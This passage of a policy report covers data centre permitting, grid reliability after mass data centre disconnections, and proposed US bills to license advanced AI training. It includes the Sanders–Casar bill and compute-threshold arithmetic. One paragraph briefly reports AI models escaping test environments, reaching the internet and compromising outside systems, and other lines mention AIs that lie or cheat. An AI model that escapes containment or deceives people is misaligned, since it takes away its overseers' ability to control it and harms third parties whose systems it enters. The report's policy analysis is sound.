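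The company relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays in one place for less than a year, and the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, accepted this. The law center argued that the exemption did not cover such large turbines. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a similar view, clarifying in a rule on new turbines that even portable ones need permits.

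On 2 July 2025 the health department gave xAI a permit, valid until January 2027, for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. By then xAI had already been running turbines at the plant for about a year.

Nobody had properly measured the air beside the site before the turbines arrived. A contractor hired by the city took samples on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants that it tested for. But it did not test for ozone, which forms downwind from the nitrogen oxides that turbines emit. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79%, while the average had hardly changed.

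These results are compatible, because two days of sampling can easily miss a peak. The results also can't show how much pollution people nearby breathed over the year. A permit issued before the turbines started could have required monitors on the ground, much as Geo-Energie Suisse recorded existing cracks in buildings at Haute-Sorne before it injected any water.

In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI over the Memphis turbines. By May 2026, Prisco reports, the NAACP in Mississippi had filed a federal suit under the Clean Air Act over turbines that xAI had run without a permit at a second site, just across the state line in Southaven. A ruling on the Southaven turbines would not directly settle whether the Memphis turbines were legal.

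### Building before the air permit

On 13 May 2026 the EPA proposed to let companies start building before they have an air permit. Without one, the existing rules prohibit permanent work on anything that will emit pollution, including its foundations and underground pipes. Under the proposal, a company could lay concrete pads, connect utilities and put up some buildings, but could not install the generators until it had the permit, according to *Accelerating AI Infrastructure*, a guide for developers by the law firm Perkins Coie.

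The EPA argued that the old wording of the air permitting rules caused delay and uncertainty that Congress never intended. A Sierra Club official replied that the government was overriding procedures that keep families safe (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*, 2026).

Justice Douglas's objection in the Fermi 1 case, about money already spent, applies here too. The EPA's answer is close to the Supreme Court majority's. Companies would build at their own risk and could not cite the money spent as a reason to avoid better pollution controls.

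As with Fermi 1, the proposal does little to reduce the pressure on the regulator, which may be a small state agency faced with a nearly finished building worth a billion dollars. The stakes are lower than with Fermi 1 because a data centre without its turbines can wait for the grid or install cleaner equipment, whereas a reactor building is useless without its reactor. The proposal is therefore reasonable for a site that will mainly use grid power, but much harder to justify for one that depends on its own turbines, because refusing the air permit would leave the building without electricity. The public could comment on the proposal until 29 June.

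### Public notice of smaller permits

The EPA also proposed to drop the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before issuing "minor source" permits, for plants whose emissions stay below certain limits. Data centres often use these permits for their backup generators (Rives, 2026, *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*). The comment period closed on 21 August, and the EPA was preparing the final rule at the end of that month.

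The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, argued that the Clean Air Act lets the EPA and the states set the amount of public participation. South Carolina's environment department made a similar argument, while Ohio's said it might keep its 30-day comment period but wanted the option to vary it. A group of 193 local organizations disagreed, writing that they often learned of a polluting plant only after construction had begun.

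A case in Covington, Georgia, supports the local groups. In November 2025 the state posted a notice on its website about a planned data centre, as federal law required. The notice led a small nonprofit to look into the project. In June the nonprofit's president, a retired IBM project executive, photographed the site, and aerial pictures followed. The pictures showed a contractor, VoltaGrid, installing gas generators, for which it had no permit. The data centre's developer had already installed 36 of its 37 diesel backup generators, also without a permit. In July the state ordered VoltaGrid to stop work.

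The notice gave the public a chance to comment, and it also brought the state unpaid help with inspections. If nobody outside an agency with few staff knows which projects to watch, the agency loses that help as well as the comments.

The Covington residents also objected to the use of two minor permits, one for the 37 diesel generators and one for VoltaGrid's 33 gas generators. Suppose a plant counts as a major source if it could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. If the diesel generators could emit 70 tons and the gas generators 80, each group would qualify for a minor permit, although the site could emit 150 tons in total. On 28 August, regulators in North Carolina approved two permits for a $10 billion data centre despite the same objection. Separate permits make sense if the two plants are independent, but generators that exist to power one data centre are not independent of each other.

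### How 1,500 megawatts left the grid

Land, air and water permits all concern the harm one site does to its surroundings. In Northern Virginia, where data centres are very concentrated, the danger came from many sites doing the same thing at once.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. This caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Equipment on the line cut each one off within 66 milliseconds, as designed, but each time the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

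Data centres have batteries that take over as soon as the voltage drops, so that the computers never lose power. After a single dip, most battery systems return to the grid almost immediately. But in an incident reviewed by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, many data centres also had systems that counted the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, a data centre switched to its backup supply and stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

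At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres.

When demand suddenly disappears, power stations produce too much electricity, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. If they rise far enough, they can damage equipment or cause other plants to disconnect. This time the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports it.

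### Why no permit covered the loss

Every company involved could have complied with all its permits. The county had approved the buildings, and the air agency had approved the generators. A utility connecting a new customer mainly had to show that it could supply the power. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of so many customers. Until 2026 the reliability rules treated data centres as ordinary customers, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, so NERC could not give them orders.

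Each data centre's settings were also sensible on their own, because switching to a battery costs almost nothing and interrupting the computers can cost a great deal. An inspector who checked the sites one at a time would have found nothing wrong. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that companies copied the same designs from one site to the next, so the sites all reacted in the same way. Rasmussen's team had found the same problem of shared causes in reactors.

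A similar but larger loss occurred on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took one line in Northern Virginia out of service and 2,970 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power. The drop in demand disturbed the voltage so much that a second group, of 1,099 megawatts, also disconnected. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, put the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its total demand and roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Its operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious harm.

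The second group makes this event more worrying than the one in 2024, because when one loss causes others, the total may be unpredictable. PJM now serves about 10,000 megawatts of large data centres and similar sites, and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030. If the same share of 40,000 megawatts disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15,000 megawatts of demand. This estimate is crude because new sites will be spread over a wider area, but nobody can safely test it on a working grid.

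### New rules for the grid

NERC issued its highest level of alert on 4 May 2026, requiring grid companies to take seven actions on how they model, study and operate large computing sites (Utility Dive). NERC addressed the alert to grid companies because it still had no authority over the data centres.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, moved to close that gap on 16 July, six days before the second event. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit mandatory standards. FERC also told NERC to write the rules for registering data centres, which would make their owners directly responsible for meeting the standards. NERC must also submit a plan for a second set of standards by 1 March 2027. FERC expects NERC to refine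 them as it gains experience, so the order is an example of planned adaptation with deadlines.

The draft standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But the first standards won't specify how large a dip a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects. NERC expects to address that in 2027.

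On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own requirements for sites to stay connected during a grid disturbance, effective 16 January 2027 (PJM (2026)). New sites of 50 megawatts or more would have to show compliance before connecting. Existing sites would have a year to comply, so the rules would be a backfit for them. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

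Savalia, whose employer would have to comply, admits that some existing data centres cannot stay connected through such a dip without new equipment. That justifies giving them time to comply rather than exempting them, because existing sites caused both events.

Texas has had its own requirements since August 2026. When the grid operator's planners are unsure how a site will behave, for instance because the company hasn't revealed its settings, they assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect. A company that proves its site can do better gets a more favourable assumption. This gives companies a reason to supply evidence, and means the operator doesn't have to find out every setting itself.

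Engineers can also run limited tests. Savalia describes trials that raise and lower a site's voltage by 10% while the computers are running. These would reveal a badly adjusted battery system, but the voltage dips in 2024 were six to seven times as deep, and a trial at one site cannot show how a hundred sites will affect each other.

FERC has pressed grid operators to connect large customers faster. On 18 June it ordered six of them to justify or change their rules. In response, PJM has proposed to let some data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A site that failed to do so would lose the service for 120 days the first time and permanently the second, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Few of the other permits a data centre needs have a condition that is as easy to check and carries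 as severe a penalty.

### What towns know when they vote

A county board voting on a data centre may not know who will use it. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which can cover the customer's name and how much power and water the site will need. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since landowners raise their prices when they learn that a rich buyer is interested. But the agreements can keep residents from learning facts that officials are supposed to weigh in a zoning decision. Prisco, who advises developers, warns them that secrecy now tends to lead to refusal.

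A town also has little expertise of its own to judge the figures it does receive. Cambridge's council similarly lacked expertise in 1976, but it had a review board, and few towns voting on a data centre have anything like one.

Better information may come from the US Energy Information Administration, which in March 2026 began a voluntary pilot survey of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. The survey covers grid electricity, on-site generation, cooling, floor area and computing equipment. The agency has confirmed that a compulsory national survey will follow. Prisco tells companies to check whether their non-disclosure agreements conflict with it. The survey would let a town compare a developer's forecast with the record of similar sites, which towns now lack.

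### Moratoria and ballot measures

Many places have responded by trying to stop construction. *Environmental Permitting for AI Data Centers* (Arensberg, McIntosh and Sandick, 2026) reports that by May 2026 more than ten states had considered moratorium bills and members of Congress had proposed a national moratorium. New York's bill would halt construction for three years, and Vermont's until July 2030. Denver, St. Charles in Missouri and several Indiana counties adopted moratoria, and Monroe Township in New Jersey banned data centres altogether.

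Voters in one Missouri city replaced half the council over a data centre, and Ohio residents were campaigning in the spring for a ballot measure to ban the largest ones permanently. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition had disrupted in the first three months of 2026. The count includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so it is a better measure of how widespread the opposition is than of how much it has stopped.

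The federal government, by contrast, issued an executive order in July 2025 telling agencies to speed up permits for data centre projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. In another order that December, it threatened states that restrict AI.

A moratorium is most useful if someone uses the time to find out what the authority needs to know. Cambridge used its seven-month pause to hear evidence and write an ordinance. Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027 for data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it and the veto stood. A separate Maine law took effect that excluded data centres from certain tax incentives and set up an advisory council to study how the state should regulate them.

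## Proposals to license the training of advanced AI

A company needs permits for a data centre's noise, fumes, water and power, but none for the AI model it trains inside. Two bills in the U.S. Congress would change that. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require federal permission to develop and release the most advanced models. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity bills. Congress has passed neither bill. Several states require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not require them to get permission.

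### Building, training run, model or developer

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. They then refine and test the model before releasing it. A licence could apply to the building that houses the chips, the training run, the finished model or the company.

| Licence for | What it could catch | What it could miss |
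|---|---|---|
| The building | New sites with enough power and chips for large training runs | Training in existing buildings, or across several small ones |
| The training run | A dangerous model before it exists | Later improvements that need little computing |
| The model | Dangerous abilities that tests reveal before release | Harm during development and testing |
| The developer | Weak security or careless management across all its models | Companies too small to need a licence, and thieves who copy a model |

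Regulators could license the data centre, the training run or the finished model. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can train a chatbot or forecast the weather. Licensing the training run is more precise and comes early enough to prevent harm, but officials would have to predict what the model will be able to do. They can test a finished model directly, but it may already have caused damage by then.

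In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A licence needed only for release would not have covered those tests. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta acknowledged a similar incident.

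Later changes to a model are also easy to miss. Suppose an authority licenses a training run of 5 × 10^25 computing operations. A year later, the company uses 2% as much computing, or 10^24 operations, to teach the model to break into networks. A rule that applied only to individual runs above 10^25 operations would not cover the change that mattered most. A licence for the developer could close this gap by requiring the company to report such changes.

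### From the 2023 papers to the first bills

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology executives and researchers signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

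Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. They argued that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, that developers could not reliably prevent misuse, and that models could spread quickly after release. They proposed safety standards and reporting to the government, and discussed licences for releasing the most advanced models and perhaps for developing them.

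President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, but it did not let the government block those runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that its sponsors wanted to cover only models that could cause massive harm without sufficient safeguards. Because such models are hard to identify directly, the bill relied partly on whether training used more than a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold. A U.S. Senate bill from the previous Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created that office in the Department of Commerce.

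### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

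Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The department's secretary could later update the criteria for advanced AI (The News International, *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*).

After the pause, a developer would need permission at several stages:

1. It would obtain a federal charter and give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities.
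2. It would submit a plan before developing an advanced model.
3. The department would monitor the model for dangerous abilities during development.
4. The developer would need final approval before releasing the model.

The bill would license both the developer and the model, and give the government a chance to intervene before training. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the plans and the final approval, and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes the charter. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a model from the internet, change it or disable it. The department could therefore still act after granting permission.

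Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and a 10-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The definition of superintelligence is much less exact than the compute threshold. Before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar released a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers systems that exceed, rather than match, human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Neither specifies how to count domains or whether to compare systems with an average person or the best expert.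 A model could outperform most people at most office work long before it outperformed the leading specialist in each field.

The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people, modifying a system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A literal ban on deception might cover models already in use. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in September that today's AIs appear to lie or cheat occasionally, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Casar says nobody will take away people's ChatGPT, so the sponsors presumably intend a narrower ban.

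The length of the pause would depend on the new department, whose secretary would sit in the president's cabinet. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A president who opposed the law could leave the department understaffed, which would prolong the pause, or have it quickly write weak rules, which would end the pause.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda, though it is unclear how many moderates will agree. The bill expires when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it,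 and Trump could veto it if it passes.

### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, is its House sponsor (Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site counts as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

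A site smaller than 20 megawatts could still be covered, because it could meet the first test. The second test is not limited to AI, so it would cover a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather. The bill also treats "otherwise connected" sites under common control as one data centre. A company could divide a training run between two buildings 50 miles apart, but the bill does not specify whether a fibre-optic cable between them would count as a connection.

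The moratorium would stop work on half-built sites and upgrades to existing ones, but companies could keep training models on the chips they already had. A company with 100,000 chips could train a more dangerous model the day after the moratorium began.

To lift the freeze, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- share the economic gains with workers and prevent job losses
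- stop new AI data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies
- require union jobs and let affected communities reject a site

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. The bill does not specify what would satisfy most of the conditions. For example, it does not say how widely companies must share their gains. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they have more political than legal force.

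The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for building without a permit. Its supporters can point to public opposition to data centres, since voters approved about 33 of roughly 45 local measures against them in November. However, Landes notes that most of those campaigns were about utility bills, noise and infrastructure.

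### Narrower bills in Washington and London

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), would make testing compulsory through a new Department of Energy programme, without a general pause. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have to submit their models before release or face daily fines. Only Congress could change the threshold. Having to submit a model for testing is a weaker condition than having to pass a test, and the bill would not stop a company from training the model.

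Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

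Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have proposed independent audits and giving the government power to intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Their earlier "Great American AI Act" draft relied mainly on voluntary standards and incident reports, and would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models.

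Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the UK House of Lords in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, and companies that develop or use AI would have to appoint a responsible officer. The bill leaves many details to later regulations and does not require a licence for training. Bills from individual members seldom become law without the government's support.

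### How much is 10^25 operations?

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed during training. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

They would reach 10^25 operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. The time depends on the number of chips:

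| Chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

In a 90-day training run, the company with 100,000 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, 31 times the bill's threshold of 10^25. Almost any serious training run at a large compute facility would therefore exceed the threshold, so it could not separate the most dangerous models from the rest. An inspector who visited weekly could also miss the whole period in which a model crossed the threshold, so the authority would need to receive plans beforehand or monitor the chips continuously.

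The threshold would also cover much smaller companies. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 chips and reach the threshold in 20 days. A site just below one bill's 20-megawatt limit could therefore train many models above the other bill's threshold of 10^25 operations.

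The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The proposed pause would therefore apply to new models trained with as little as half the computing used for GPT-4, which people have used for more than three years. Developers have since found ways to get much more ability from the same amount of computing, so GPT-4's record does not prove that every new model trained with that amount would be safe.

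Those improvements could also make the threshold too high. Suppose the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability halves every year. A model that needs 8 × 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 in three years and could fall below the threshold soon afterwards. Cheaper chips would also push a growing number of harmless models above it, so a fixed threshold can become too lax for some models and too strict for others at the same time.

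The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. This makes the threshold useful for deciding which companies must notify the government, as the NIH used its 10-litre limit to decide which recombinant DNA work needed special approval. Exceeding the threshold is much less suitable as the only reason to forbid a training run.

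The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, 10^25, with milder consequences. The Act presumes that a model above it poses a "systemic risk", but the developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A harmless model wrongly included would face extra tests and paperwork in Europe but a halt of unknown length under the American bill, so a threshold that works for the Act may be far too low for the bill.

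### The rules already in place

Existing laws and agreements mostly require disclosure. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the Illinois law with those in New York and California. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the deadlines for the White House commitments, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have accepted.

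| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
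| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the largest models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | None |

Disclosure can still change what a company does. If an audit finds that a developer has ignored its own safety plan, customers and investors may leave, and lawyers can use the findings in court. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. But its law applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that size could easily pay the fine to avoid delaying an important model.

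The European law lets the Commission stop a model when there is evidence of a problem, but it does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before training or release. Withdrawing a model will not recover copies that users have already downloaded, so the power is much more effective for a model that runs only on the developer's computers.

In June 2026, before the White House Accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The September commitments add outside audits but leave that policy unchanged. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government a legal power to stop it.

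### Objections to licensing

Opponents say a compute threshold will soon be out of date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act addresses this by letting the new department change the threshold, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves changes to Congress. The department could respond to new evidence much faster than Congress, but it could also raise the threshold under pressure from companies. Requiring the department to review the threshold every year and publish its reasons would make such pressure easier to see.

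Companies could also stay below the threshold by splitting a training run into parts. Two runs of 6 × 10^24 operations would each be under it but together exceed it. The authority could count all the computing that contributed to the finished model, including computing by contractors. That would close the simplest loophole, but inspectors would need reliable records to prove that two runs belonged to the same model.

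It is harder to stop developers from moving abroad. *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* discusses an earlier proposal from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. A commenter on the post argued that France built an excellent nuclear industry without the NRC, and that scientists barred from risky virus research in the United States could do it in Norway or Wuhan. The French example is weak, since France had its own nuclear safety authorities. The virus example is much closer to AI, because the harm from an accident could spread worldwide from the country with the weakest rules.

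The moratorium bill would address this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. But the ban would begin immediately, before the United States had passed such laws itself, so it could cut off most American allies. It would also do little about countries that can make their own chips. Sanders and Casar also want international agreements. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did too. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, which makes an agreement unlikely while he is president.

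A unilateral pause could be worthwhile if American companies were far enough ahead that stopping them delayed the most dangerous models everywhere. If foreign developers were close behind, the delay would be short and the United States would have less influence over what they built. Trump calls the American lead large, but it may shrink during a pause.

Another objection is that licences protect established companies. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 0.1% to the costs of a company spending $20 billion, but 20% to those of one spending $100 million. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the licence could cost more than the computing. Raising the threshold or charging smaller developers less would help.

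The framework behind Anthropic's draft exempts smaller companies. According to Baker Botts, it covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This protects competition, but the framework would not cover a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how Congress writes these rules, although this exemption would favour its smaller rivals. Truthout raises a different conflict of interest, that AI companies might pay the evaluators who review them. A public fund could pay the evaluators instead, with money collected from all developers.

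Opponents also argue that a government cannot license AI without an agreed standard of safety. Casar replies that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. The AEC licensed reactors under a law that never defined "adequate protection", so licensing is possible without an exact standard. But the AEC could calculate how much radiation a leak would release, and it is unclear whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough to make similar licensing decisions.

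Anthropic's draft has a more definite standard, but its figures of $1 billion and 50 people specify only how large the harm must be, not how likely. The government would also have to persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable and near. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the developer would have to satisfy the department before releasing a model. If the evidence is too weak to convince anyone, the model could therefore be released under Anthropic's draft but not under the bill.

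## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No American regulator has yet had to decide whether a company may train an AI model. Regulators have made comparable decisions about reactors, gene-splicing laboratories, geothermal wells, rockets and data centres. The table compares those decisions. It has separate rows for the geothermal projects that caused damage and for the one at Haute-Sorne, which has caused none so far.

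| Case | What stood in for a full test | Who supplied missing expertise | Could anyone stop it quickly? | Did small failures give warning? | Later revisions | Planned or forced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First power reactors | Small experiments, distance, containment | Advisory committee, applicants, government laboratories | Chain reaction yes, heat no | Yes, but regulators missed some | Mostly tighter | Mostly forced |
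| Recombinant DNA | Weakened bacteria, sealed laboratories, animal tests | Biologists, many of whom used the technique | Experiments yes, escaped bacteria no | No known harm to warn of | Mostly looser | Partly planned |
| Basel and Pohang | Earthquake thresholds during full injections | Operators; outside experts mainly afterwards | Pumps yes, earthquakes no | Yes | Basel ended, Pohang looser | Forced |
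| Haute-Sorne | A small injection | Independent experts, public seismologists | Pumps yes, earthquakes perhaps not | No damaging earthquake so far | Tighter | Both |
| Starship | Flights over the sea, records of other rockets | Mainly SpaceX | Rocket usually, falling debris no | Yes | More launches, larger closed areas | Both |
| New reactor designs | Analysis, tests of parts, prototypes | National laboratories, applicants | Chain reaction yes, heat no | Too early to tell | Mostly looser | Ordered by Congress and the president |
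| Data centres on the grid | Experience with ordinary customers | Utilities, data centre engineers | Yes, within minutes in 2026 | Yes | Tighter | Forced, with more rules planned |

In most of these cases, harm could continue long after the operator stopped the activity. Basel's largest earthquake came five hours after engineers turned off the pumps, and a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. The grid is the main exception. In the other cases, stop thresholds low enough to allow for the delay will cause some unnecessary interruptions.

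Small failures were useful warnings only when somebody had the job of comparing them. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, valves and instruments had malfunctioned in similar ways at other plants. Nobody had put the reports together or passed them on, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by the NRC's own historians. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study data from operating plants. Such warnings are much easier to recognise afterwards, because investigators search for the small failures that preceded a disaster and seldom count those that led to nothing.

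Regulators mostly tightened permits after accidents and loosened them when none occurred. We can't tell from the direction of the change whether they learned anything. In IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, the engineer Granger Morgan describes a rule that required extra metal in cast parts because casting was unreliable. Engineers now understand casting well, but the rule is still in force.

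### The 2010 survey of planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that deliberately update their rules. They counted a programme as planned adaptation only if it committed in advance to reconsidering the policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather evidence for that review.

The researchers collected 32 federal initiatives, including 19 agency programmes on the environment, health or safety. More than half failed an earlier check, because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they changed only minor matters such as paperwork. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. The FAA had planned to ask the public regularly to name its "worst three" rules, but the researchers found no sign that it had done so.

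Other programmes failed in one of two ways:

- **Changing without learning:** an agency altered or abolished rules without a serious attempt to find out what effects they had had.
- **Learning without changing:** an agency studied the effects of its rules but made no evident attempt to adjust them. The federal highway safety agency published many such studies, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

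Only five programmes qualified, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In the aviation programme, the National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, rather than following a fixed schedule. FAA staff may help but take no part in deciding the probable cause. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight.

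In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that planned adaptation generally came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. Agencies had understandable reasons to resist it. Companies may be reluctant to obey a rule that could soon change, and may prefer even a rule they dislike to an unpredictable one. Officials with small budgets would rather spend them on new rules.

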